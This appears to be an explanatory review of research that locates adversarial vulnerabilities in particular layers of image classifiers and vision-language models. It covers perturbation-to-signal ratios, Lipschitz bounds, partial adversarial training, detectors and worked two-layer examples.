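# Localising adversarial vulnerabilities to specific layers of neural networks

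## What does it mean to blame one layer for an adversarial failure?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose weights are internal numbers learned from labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

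A neural network's layers process an image one after another, and localising the vulnerability means working out which layers are responsible for the wrong label. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to use the answer to guide network design. The standard defence retrains the whole network without explaining why the retrained network resists attack. Knowing which layers matter would show engineers where to start looking for a structure that resists attack by construction. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, also had a more practical reason. If the fault lay in the layers near the output, researchers could compute and store the outputs of the earlier layers once, then study attacks on the stored data, which would be much faster.

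A layer can be "responsible" for an adversarial failure in several senses. Two methods that measure different senses can identify different layers of the same network for the same image, which is where much of the disagreement in this field starts.

### The network as a chain of layers

Write x for the picture, as a long list of numbers with one entry per pixel and colour, and set h₀ = x. Each layer is a function that takes the output of the layer before it:

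hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The vector hₗ is the hidden representation after layer l. Early layers are those nearer the image and late layers those nearer the output.

Most layers in an image classifier are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position, so a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge, produces a high value wherever it occurs. A non-linear function follows, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling shrinks the representation by replacing each small patch of values with its maximum or average. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + gₗ(hₗ₋₁), so the layer only has to compute a correction to its input.

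The final linear layer turns the last hidden representation, z, into one score per class. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, writes the score for each class k as an inner product, z · wₖ, where wₖ is that class's weight vector. The network returns the class with the highest score.

Most of the experiments use VGG, a plain stack of convolutions and pooling layers, and ResNet, which adds residual connections. Siddiqui and Breuel divide both into six modules at the points where the representation shrinks. These are the max-pooling layers in VGG and the convolutions with a stride of two in ResNet, whose grid of weights moves two positions at a time. Bakiskan and colleagues work layer by layer, so they have to decide where to list ResNet's shortcuts, which run alongside other layers. They put each shortcut after the layers it bypasses and admit that the placement is somewhat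 arbitrary. A residual network is strictly a chain only if hₗ includes everything that passes forward at that depth, including what the shortcut carries.

### Attacks, and how well networks withstand them

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the picture, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. Most commonly, no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The usual budget on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million larger training pictures in a thousand classes, is 4/255.

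Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way of finding a harmful perturbation. It needs a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low score, and it needs full access to the weights. Starting from zero or from random noise within the budget, it repeats one update:

δᵢ₊₁ = clip( δᵢ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δᵢ), y ) ) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each entry of the image to raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moves the image entry by a fixed step α in that direction, and then clips the total change to between −ε and ε. When Siddiqui and Breuel train networks against PGD on CIFAR-10, they use seven steps of 2/255, so a change that starts at zero and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four steps.

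The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all the layers, from the output back to the image. To a first approximation, the damage from a small perturbation is therefore a product with one factor per layer. The product can be large because one factor is large or because many factors each slightly exceed one, and in either case halving any single factor halves the product. This makes it hard to blame one layer, and PGD doesn't show which layer failed because it attacks the network as a whole.

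Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under a stated attack. Small choices in the test affect it. Siddiqui and Breuel, for instance, direct their attack against the true label rather than the network's current label, because attacking the current label could push a misread picture into the correct class and inflate the result. A measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, since an untried attack might lower it. Some defences inflate the figure through gradient masking, whether or not their designers intend it. They spoil the gradients that PGD follows without removing the harmful perturbations. Most researchers therefore now test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

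RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack. In its CIFAR-10 table, a network trained in the normal way, without a defence, labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training is the defence behind nearly every high entry in the table. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, state it as two nested problems, where θ stands for all the weights in the network:

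min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) )

Adversarial training combines two problems. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each training picture, which projected gradient descent (PGD) solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so new ones have to be generated throughout training, which can make it between 3 and 30 times slower. Because training updates every layer, we can't tell from a successful run which updates mattered.

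The 2018 network that established this form of training has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network now at the top of the leaderboard, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean pictures. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher robust accuracy of 74.97%, with 95.76% on clean pictures, for a large vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best AutoAttack result is 62.12%, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues report a higher 71.0% on an ImageNet test set of 5,000 pictures in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), where they used their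 AdvXL method to train a network of one billion weights on a billion pictures. Huang and colleagues, working more recently with mid-sized networks, report lower figures of 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet.

The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures and more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures under attack, even though the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large. These scores are only upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack can lower them. A network using MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the hidden activations, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its score drops to 73.10%, which puts it in second place, under an attack that replaces the operator with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The ImageNet entry at 62.12% uses the same operator but was scored with AutoAttack alone.

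Adversarially trained models also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared those on the leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. A repair that only makes a network ignore part of its input would cause a similar loss.

### Four senses of responsibility

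The most literal reading of the question is about size. A perturbation that starts out tiny ends up changing the scores by a large amount, so it must grow somewhere relative to the signal that carries it. Bakiskan and colleagues track this with the perturbation-to-signal ratio, or PSR:

PSRₗ = ‖hₗ(x + δ) − hₗ(x)‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖

PSRₗ is the size of the change in layer l's output divided by the size of its clean output. This division makes layers of different widths and scales comparable. The layer gain is PSRₗ divided by PSRₗ₋₁. A gain above one means that the layer amplifies the disturbance more than the picture, and in this sense the layers with the largest gains are responsible for the failure. A later section, "How much does a small disturbance grow at each layer?", reports the measurements.

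The ratio measures only size, not direction, so Bakiskan and colleagues treat it as approximate. Direction can matter a lot in the final linear layer. Wang shows that the relative change in a class's score equals the relative size of the disturbance in z multiplied by |cos γ| / |cos θ|, where γ is the angle between the disturbance and the class's weight vector, and θ is the angle between z and that vector. The fraction is therefore the layer gain for that score. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Wang found that θ averages 66.81° for the correct class, which gives a cosine of about 0.39. A disturbance exactly along that class's weight vector then has a gain of roughly 2.5, while one of the same size at right angles to it has a gain of zero.

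People who ask where a network "goes wrong" often mean the layer at which the hidden representation stops looking like a cat and starts looking like a lorry. To find it, the experimenter trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, at each layer to predict the label from the hidden representations of many clean pictures. Given an attacked picture, the early probes may still predict the right label while the later ones predict the wrong one, and the experimenter blames the layer where the prediction changes. This layer need not have a high gain. The disturbance can grow a great deal in earlier layers without moving the representation across the probe's boundary, then move it across in a layer that adds almost nothing to the disturbance's size.

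A probe is only one possible reader of a representation, though, and when it fails a better reader might succeed. The sense that concerns lost information sets a stricter test. Suppose two pictures x and x′ belong to different classes, and that perturbations δ and δ′ within the budget give

hₗ(x + δ) = hₗ(x′ + δ′)

This is a feature collision. Every later layer receives identical input in the two cases and must produce identical output, so the network is bound to misread one of the pictures, whatever the weights further on. The collision also persists to the end of the chain, which means that for a given pair of attacked pictures there is a definite first layer at which it occurs. Pooling shows the mechanism plainly, since the maximum of 5 and 1 equals the maximum of 5 and 4. All pooling discards something, and most of it is harmless; the damage comes when the discarded part was the only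 thing that separated the classes. (The evidence on which layers do this comes under "Which layers discard information that no later layer can recover?")

The fourth sense, which engineers tend to care about most, concerns remedies. A layer is responsible if changing only its weights would have prevented the failure. Partial adversarial training tests this. Siddiqui and Breuel take a normally trained network, erase the weights of some modules, and retrain those modules on attacked pictures while the rest stay frozen. They also retrain parts of a robust network on clean pictures to see which changes destroy its robustness. Bakiskan and colleagues use a similar two-stage scheme but add a control. Erasing and retraining a layer disturbs the network whatever the training data, so they retrain the same layers once on attacked pictures and once on clean ones, and compare the results. Both groups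 conclude that the early layers matter most.

Siddiqui and Breuel's two experiments distinguish two easily confused claims. Retraining a layer is sufficient if the network becomes robust when only that layer changes. Retraining it is necessary if the network cannot become robust while that layer keeps its old weights. If several layers are each sufficient, none of them is necessary.

Wang's work shows that changing the last layer can also help. Wang replaced the final linear layer of a ResNet-34 with a rule that gives each class a central point in the space of z and picks the class whose point is nearest. Neither network had adversarial training. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy collapsed at very small perturbations, while the network with the distance rule kept much of its accuracy. This suggests that the last layer is partly to blame.

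The comparison supports a modest version of that conclusion. A different final layer changes the gradients that reach the layers beneath it during training, so the two networks may differ in more than their last step. The test also used a single gradient-based attack rather than the full AutoAttack set. Wang's complete defence, which builds on the distance rule, includes an abrupt selection step that blocks gradients, and Wang warns that testing it naively would give a false sense of security. The result does not contradict the retraining experiments, because Siddiqui and Breuel changed the weights of the last layers but kept their form, whereas Wang changed the form.

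### A network with two layers

A network small enough to work out by hand can show how the four senses differ. It takes two coordinates as input, and the example input is (1, 0.1). Layer 1 multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 10. Layer 2 adds the two results to give a score. A positive score means class A, the correct class for this input, and a negative score means class B.

On the clean input, layer 1 gives (1, 1) and the score is 2. The score equals the first coordinate plus ten times the second, so it rises with both, and an attacker who wants to lower it should subtract the full budget from each. PGD finds this in a single step, because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere. Let the budget be 0.25, which is far more generous than 8/255 but keeps the figures readable. (Anything above 2/11, or about 0.18, would do.)

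| Stage | Clean value | Attacked value | PSR | Layer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.1) | (0.75, −0.15) | 0.35 | – |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (0.75, −1.5) | 1.78 | 5.05 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | −0.75 | 1.38 | 0.77 |

The score falls from 2 to −0.75, and the network returns class B. Judged by growth, layer 1 is responsible, because it multiplies the PSR by five while layer 2 slightly reduces it. Of the 2.75 fall in the score, 2.5 comes through the coordinate that layer 1 multiplies by ten.

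Probing can point to a different layer. After layer 1 the first hidden value is 0.75, still positive, so a probe that reads this value alone returns class A. The answer changes to B only after layer 2, so the readout sense points to layer 2. But a probe that adds the two coordinates places the change at layer 1, because it returns class A on the attacked input, where the sum is 0.6, and class B after layer 1, where the sum is −0.75. Both probes are legitimate linear classifiers, and which one training produces would depend on the data.

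Layer 1 loses no information, since dividing the second coordinate of its output by ten recovers its input exactly. Layer 2 combines two numbers into one. The attacked input reaches it as (0.75, −1.5) and leaves as −0.75. An untouched input of (−0.75, 0) reaches layer 2 unchanged and also leaves as −0.75. If the true class of that second input is B, the two have collided, and nothing placed after layer 2 could tell them apart.

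Changing either layer can repair the failure. Setting the weight on the second coordinate to zero, in layer 1 or in layer 2, changes the attacked score to 0.75 and restores class A. Reducing the weight to any positive value below half its present one (below 5 in layer 1 or below 0.5 in layer 2) is enough to protect this input against every perturbation in the budget. The score depends only on the product of the two weights, so changing one layer at a time cannot show which weight was at fault. The repair may also cause errors on other inputs. For example, an input of (−0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.8 in the original network and −0.2 once the second coordinate has no weight. If it belongs to class A, the repaired network misclassifies it even without an attack.

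Even the table's result on growth is less secure than it looks, because an equivalent network can show the growth in a different layer. We can move the factor of ten from layer 1 to layer 2, so that layer 1 passes its input on unchanged and layer 2 adds the first coordinate to ten times the second. The new network gives the same score as the old one for every input, so it fails under the same perturbation. But the PSR now stays at 0.35 after layer 1 and jumps to 1.38 after layer 2, which makes layer 2 the amplifying layer. Networks with ReLU functions allow similar changes. Multiplying one channel's weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling a whole layer evenly does not affect the PSR, because the factor cancels, but rescaling single channels can shift the apparent growth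 from one layer to its neighbour.

The same example shows why a repair should be tested with a new attack. If the second hidden value's weight in layer 2 is changed from 1 to −0.5, the clean score becomes 0.5, which is correct, and the old perturbation produces 1.5, which is correct by a wider margin. Someone who tested only the old perturbation would conclude that the network was repaired. But an attacker who subtracts 0.25 from the first coordinate and adds 0.25 to the second gets hidden values of (0.75, 3.5) and a score of −1, so the network returns class B again.

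## How much does a small disturbance grow at each layer?

Of the four senses of responsibility, growth is the easiest to measure, because it needs only one clean pass and one attacked pass through the network. The two passes give the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) after each layer, and the gain rₗ of layer l is the PSR after it divided by the PSR before it. If we multiply the gains of all L layers, every intermediate PSR cancels and only the total growth from the picture to the class scores remains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

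log PSR_L − log PSR₀ = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_L

Each layer therefore has an exact share of the growth, which is positive if the layer amplifies the disturbance relative to the signal and negative if the layer damps it. In the two-layer network of the previous section, the shares are +1.62 and −0.26 in natural logarithms.

Engineers often state such ratios in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the typical pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker shifts every pixel by the full 8/255. The picture's PSR is then about 0.063, or −24 dB. It must grow sixteenfold to reach 0 dB, where the disturbance is as large as the signal. A single layer with a gain of 16 would do this, and so would sixteen layers with a gain of 1.19 each. In the first case, all 24 dB of growth occurs at one layer, while in the second, 1.5 dB occurs at every layer.

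A gain also has two parts. Writing Δₗ for the change in layer l's output,

rₗ = (‖Δₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ₋₁‖) ÷ (‖hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖)

The first bracket is the factor by which the layer scales the disturbance, and the second is the factor by which it scales the clean signal. So a layer can have a high gain because it enlarges the disturbance or because it shrinks the signal.

The shares add up exactly because any product of positive numbers can be split this way, so the fact that they add up is no evidence that the layer with the largest share caused the failure. Halving one layer's gain also won't always halve the total, because changing a layer can alter the direction in which the disturbance reaches the next one, and so change the later gains.

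### Bounds from the weights

Anyone who has the weights can limit the growth in advance, without running an attack. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The constant cancels when we subtract the clean output from the attacked one. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the largest factor by which it stretches any vector is its largest singular value, σmax(W). The ReLU can't move two numbers further apart, because it only replaces negative values with zero. Together these facts give

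‖Δₗ‖ ≤ σmax(Wₗ) · ‖Δₗ₋₁‖

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers for network traffic, uses this inequality to argue that different layers need different amounts of regularisation. In practice, it scores each layer by the measured relative change, which is the PSR averaged over a batch. Layer Sustainability Analysis, covered in a later section, also selects layers by a relative change of this kind.

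Applying the inequality at every layer shows that the final disturbance is at most σmax(W₁) × σmax(W₂) × … × σmax(W_L) times the size of δ. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace the bound to one of the first papers on adversarial examples. They also prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But the product takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

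Even a single σmax is awkward to compute for a convolution. A convolution between two representations with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions is a matrix W with 65,536 rows and columns, or more than four billion entries. The usual algorithm, the power method, starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to unit length, until v converges to the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing out the matrix by computing WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which standard software does automatically. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) bounds σmax using only the convolution's small grid of weights, regardless of the size of the picture.

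Multiplying the bounds usually overstates the growth. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a σmax of 10, so the product is 100, yet the pair returns every input unchanged. The product is the true maximum only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the activation function, with the direction the next layer stretches most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives this misalignment as a reason the product is a bad estimate.

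Scaman and Virmaux calculate how far misalignment could inflate the product of the layers' norms in an idealised case. Let u be the leading output direction of one layer and v the leading input direction of the next, both random unit vectors with n entries. A ReLU aligns them best when it passes the entries where u and v agree in sign and blocks the others. About half of the entries agree, and for large n the average of |uᵢ||vᵢ| is 2/(πn), so the overlap is n/2 × 2/(πn) = 1/π. If each matrix also has one dominant singular value, every activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers, the product is at least π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. This figure is only a guide to the possible scale of the error because, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the singular vectors of successive layers in real networks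 are not independent.

A large singular value is also weak evidence that its own layer is vulnerable. It bounds how much the layer can stretch the disturbance, but doesn't account for how much the layer stretches the clean signal. A layer with a σmax of 5 that also stretches the clean signal fivefold has a gain of at most one, so the disturbance doesn't grow relative to the signal.

In a network with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its size over a batch of pictures, a small disturbance can grow even if the weight matrices have small singular values. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose weight matrices leave all lengths unchanged, so the product of the singular values is exactly 1. They proved that with batch normalisation the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with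 depth, even without ReLU.

Their proof uses two inputs that are almost identical, except that one contains a trace of a direction the other lacks entirely. Normalisation enlarges the trace layer by layer until the two outputs are far apart. The theory predicts that noise which adds new directions to a picture should do more harm than equally strong noise within the existing directions. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem applies when the network computes its scales from the current batch, as it does in training. Most deployed classifiers use stored averages instead, which makes batch normalisation a fixed rescaling that we can include in each layer's singular value.

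### Measured growth on CIFAR-10

Bakiskan and colleagues measured the growth directly, comparing naturally and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a VGG with 14.7 million. Their test attack was PGD with 100 steps of size 1/255, within the usual budget of 8/255. For each image, they computed the PSR after every convolutional layer, using the Euclidean norm, and plotted the distributions and their means in decibels.

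In the naturally trained network, the disturbance grew through the layers, while adversarial training limited this growth. The difference in disturbance size between the two networks increased rapidly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that a disturbance will "blow up" in later layers unless the network weakens it early. Their retraining experiments, described later, also point to the early layers.

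On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the natural and robust networks widens at each layer by the logarithm of the natural network's gain minus the logarithm of the robust network's gain. The gap therefore widens most at the layers where the two networks' gains differ most, which need not be the layers with the largest gains. For example, if an early layer has a gain of 1.5 in the natural network and 1.0 in the robust one, while a late layer has gains of 3.0 and 2.9, the gap would open almost entirely at the early layer, even though the natural network's gain is twice as large at the late layer.

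PGD also produces a different perturbation for each network, because it follows the gradients of the network it attacks. Part of the gap may therefore come from the attacks rather than the layers. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, without error bars.

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) makes a stronger claim about the early layers on weaker evidence. It compares the norms of the convolution filters in each layer of ResNet-18 networks trained at every whole-number perturbation budget from 1/255 to 12/255, and of WideResNet-28-10 networks trained at the even-numbered ones. If a patch of the input changes by Δp, the output of a filter w changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δp‖. In both architectures, the average norm was much larger in the first two layers than in the rest. The paper concludes that these two layers may alone be responsible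 for amplifying input perturbations.

Filter norms only bound how much a perturbation can grow, however, and the study did not measure how much any perturbation actually grew. The norms also depend on the scale of the weights, which may not affect the network's output. Both architectures normally use batch normalisation, and where it directly follows a convolution, doubling all the filter's weights does not change the output, because the normalisation divides the factor out. In ResNet-18, the largest filter norm in each of the first two layers also rose steadily with the training budget. If large norms made these layers vulnerable, we would expect networks trained against stronger attacks to have smaller ones.

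The study also tested rounding the hidden activations to coarser values, which should erase small disturbances. In ResNet-18, rounding helped most after the first convolution. The least robust of the four ResNet-18 networks in the study's main comparison had 19.37% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Rounding after the first convolution raised this to 24.48% against perturbations made for the unrounded network, but only to 20.78% against an attack designed to work around the rounding. For the most robust of the four, the same adapted attack reduced accuracy from 52.53% to 51.15%. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore gradient masking, and the rest is too small to show that the first layers are solely responsible.

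### Attacked pictures compared with harmlessly altered ones

Ordinary changes to a picture also disturb the hidden representations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared how these disturbances and adversarial ones grow in ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, giving 12 combinations of network and dataset. The harmless changes were random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. The attacks were PGD, its single-step relative FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

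Their measure divides the squared change by the number of entries in the representation, Dₖ, rather than by the size of the clean signal:

dₖ = ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001)

Aₖ is the growth from one stage of the network to the next, and the small constant prevents division by zero. Yun and colleagues set a limit for each step between stages at three standard deviations above its mean Aₖ under the harmless changes. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.51% of attacked pictures and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked pictures, the largest Aₖ made up 70.17% of the sum over all steps on average.

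| Data | Networks | Most frequent place of the largest growth | Mean share of the largest step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Last hidden representation to class scores | 89.91, 75.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Last hidden representation to class scores | 67.01, 62.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 59.80, 50.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Fourth to fifth stage | 79.61, 77.57 |
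| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 75.69, 71.36 |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Picture to first stage | 53.23, 78.44 |

In ten of the twelve combinations, the largest growth usually occurs late in the network. On CIFAR-10 it occurs at the last step. The apparent conflict with Bakiskan and colleagues may arise because they recorded the PSR only after convolutional layers, so their curves would not show a jump at the final linear layer. They also compared two networks, while Yun and colleagues looked for the largest growth within a single network.

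The normalisation may also explain part of the pattern in the table. The last hidden representation of a ResNet-18 has 512 entries. If the final layer leaves the Euclidean size of the disturbance unchanged, dividing by the number of entries gives an Aₖ of about 512/10 = 51.2 on CIFAR-10, 5.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.512 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The measure inflates the final step on CIFAR-10 and shrinks it on ImageNet. This makes the location of the largest step less informative, but it does not undermine the contrast between attacked and harmless pictures, since both are normalised in the same way.

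Adding up the Aₖ rather than their logarithms also makes growth look more concentrated. If one of eight steps has a growth factor of 16 and the other seven have a factor of 2, the largest makes up 53% of the sum of the factors but only 36% of the sum of the logarithms, which corresponds to the total growth.

Random noise is a fairer comparison with attacks than the other two harmless changes, crops and flips. A crop or a flip can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the disturbance starts large and has less room to grow. Yun and colleagues tested a score that combines the largest Aₖ with a check on the network's output. When they set its threshold from noise alone, it flagged 79.83% of attacked pictures, compared with 88.41% when they used all three harmless changes. The difference between attacks and harmless changes therefore seems to be real, although the noise-only threshold also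 flagged 65.60% of cropped pictures.

Computing Aₖ requires the clean picture, which a deployed system does not have. Yun and colleagues therefore built a detector that takes a single picture and checks for inconsistencies between the network's layers. One part uses small networks, trained on clean pictures, to reconstruct the intermediate representations from the last one, and flags large errors concentrated in a few layers. The other part applies slight learned transformations to the picture and checks whether the output changes unusually much compared with the hidden representations.

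The results are AUC scores, which give the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked picture higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached 99.85% against FGSM, 99.99% against AutoAttack and 95.95% against Square, an attack that uses no gradients. For a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it reached 99.99% against PGD and 91.19% against Carlini–Wagner.

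These attackers did not know about the detector. Yun and colleagues also ran a PGD attack that lowers the detection score while it raises the classification loss. They counted an attack as a success only if the network misclassified the picture and the detector missed it. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean pictures, the system withstood only 20.72% to 23.39% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When they placed the same detector on an adversarially trained classifier, the figure was about 93%. (This is not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because it leaves out pictures that the network misread before the attack and counts detection as a defence.)

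The adaptive attack shows that a network can fail without the inconsistencies the detector checks for. Even with AutoAttack, a standard attack, about a fifth of the pictures stayed within the limit at every step. Standard attacks thus often cause a few large shifts, but an attack can succeed without them.

### Growth that comes from a shrinking signal

Most work on singular values concerns the largest ones, but *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) examines the smallest. A layer almost erases directions whose singular values are near zero. The paper studies Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, which take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer.

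Such directions matter because a gain can be high when the signal is weak. Suppose a hidden vector has an entry of 1 in a direction the next layer ignores and an entry of 0.1 in a direction it passes on unchanged. An attack that removes the 0.1 changes the vector by only about a tenth of its size but reduces the layer's output to zero. The PSR therefore rises from about 0.1 to 1 across the layer, even though the layer's largest singular value is only 1.

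Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found signs of this drift. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with an existing method that does not use singular values. In some of the feed-forward layers, the attacked representations aligned more closely with the ten directions of smallest singular value, while their alignment with the ten largest stayed the same or fell. The attention layers showed no such trend. Weak directions were fairly common. Excluding attention, the smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 24.90% of the weight matrices in Qwen2.5-VL, 27.67% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12.22% in Gemma 3. The largest singular value was above 10 in between 11% and 19% of them.

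They then built an attack that pushes representations towards the weak directions. In Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest version used this objective alone. At budgets of about 0.5 to 1.25 colour steps out of 255, it reduced the similarity between the clean and attacked answers by 7.90% to 19.74% more than the best rival attack did. Pushing towards the strong directions instead had little effect. In Gemma 3, the advantage over rival attacks was at most 0.80%.

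The comparison of weak and strong directions is useful evidence because the researchers changed the direction deliberately rather than only observing it. It is weaker evidence about which layers are responsible, because they tested each layer on a small validation set and targeted those that gave the strongest attacks. The networks also generate text, so the result may not carry over to the classifiers in the other experiments.

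### Random noise as a contrast

If depth alone made networks amplify small errors, random noise should grow too. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measured this growth to predict how coarsely one can round a network's numbers before its accuracy collapses. Tarawneh added independent noise to every layer's weights and hidden activations, in proportion to their typical size, but left the input image unchanged. The amplification G is the relative change in the output per unit of relative noise.

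Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up on average. G² is therefore a sum with one term for each place where noise enters. In plain fully connected networks, G² grew roughly in proportion to depth, and each hidden layer added about 2 to 3.

In most of the trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, G stayed flat or fell slightly as depth increased. If every layer contributed equally, G would grow as the square root of depth, an exponent of 0.5. The measured exponent was −0.03 for plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and −0.06 for standard vision transformers. These networks slightly damped random errors, whereas the naturally trained network of Bakiskan and colleagues strongly amplified a disturbance found with PGD. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different networks and introduced the disturbance in different places, but it suggests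 that adversarial growth depends more on the direction of the disturbance than on the number of layers it passes through.

Tarawneh also trained fully connected networks with the random noise present. This reduced the sensitivity of every layer by a factor of two to five, and the reduction was smallest in the last third of the network. Bakiskan and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern for training against attacks, but in Tarawneh's networks the benefit was not concentrated in the first few layers.

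### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The layer where a disturbance seems to grow most can depend on how the disturbance is measured. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) used 1,000 pictures from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and followed the attacked versions through five networks, including VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet. The Euclidean distance between clean and attacked representations, divided by the number of entries, stayed small in the convolutional layers and jumped at the last fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the representations, grew in the convolutional layers and nearly vanished at the last layer in every network except the ResNet.

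Dividing by the number of entries explains some of the jump. If each of a vector's n entries changes by a typical amount a, the Euclidean distance is a√n and the divided distance is a/√n, which is larger for shorter vectors. The last layer of a VGG-19 turns 4,096 entries into one score per class. With 200 classes, the measure would rise by a factor of √(4096/200) ≈ 4.5 even if the typical change per entry stayed the same. The PSR avoids this problem because its numerator and denominator have the same number of entries.

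The PSR still depends on the norm. For example, if a clean representation has 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, a change of 0.5 in every entry has a PSR of 0.5 under both the Euclidean norm and the largest-entry norm. A change of 10 in a single entry has a PSR of 0.1 under the Euclidean norm and 10 under the largest-entry norm. A layer that turned the first change into the second would therefore have a gain of 0.2 under the Euclidean norm and 20 under the largest-entry norm. Attackers usually work within a limit on the largest entry, while most of these measurements use the Euclidean norm. The definition of the PSR gives no reason to prefer either.

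Even with a different norm, much of a disturbance may have no effect on the predicted class. For example, adding 5 to every class score produces a large PSR but does not change the label. Tarawneh found that the plain norm of the scores gave erratic results in language models, and instead weighted each change in the scores by its effect on the predicted probabilities, so that a shift common to all the scores adds nothing to the measurement. The weighting made little difference to how amplification changed with depth when there were ten classes, but it mattered far more in language models, which choose among about 50,000 possible next tokens. The same weighting extends to hidden layers through the derivatives of the scores, so it could replace the plain norm when assigning growth to layers. However, Tarawneh applied it to random noise and rounding errors, not to attacks.

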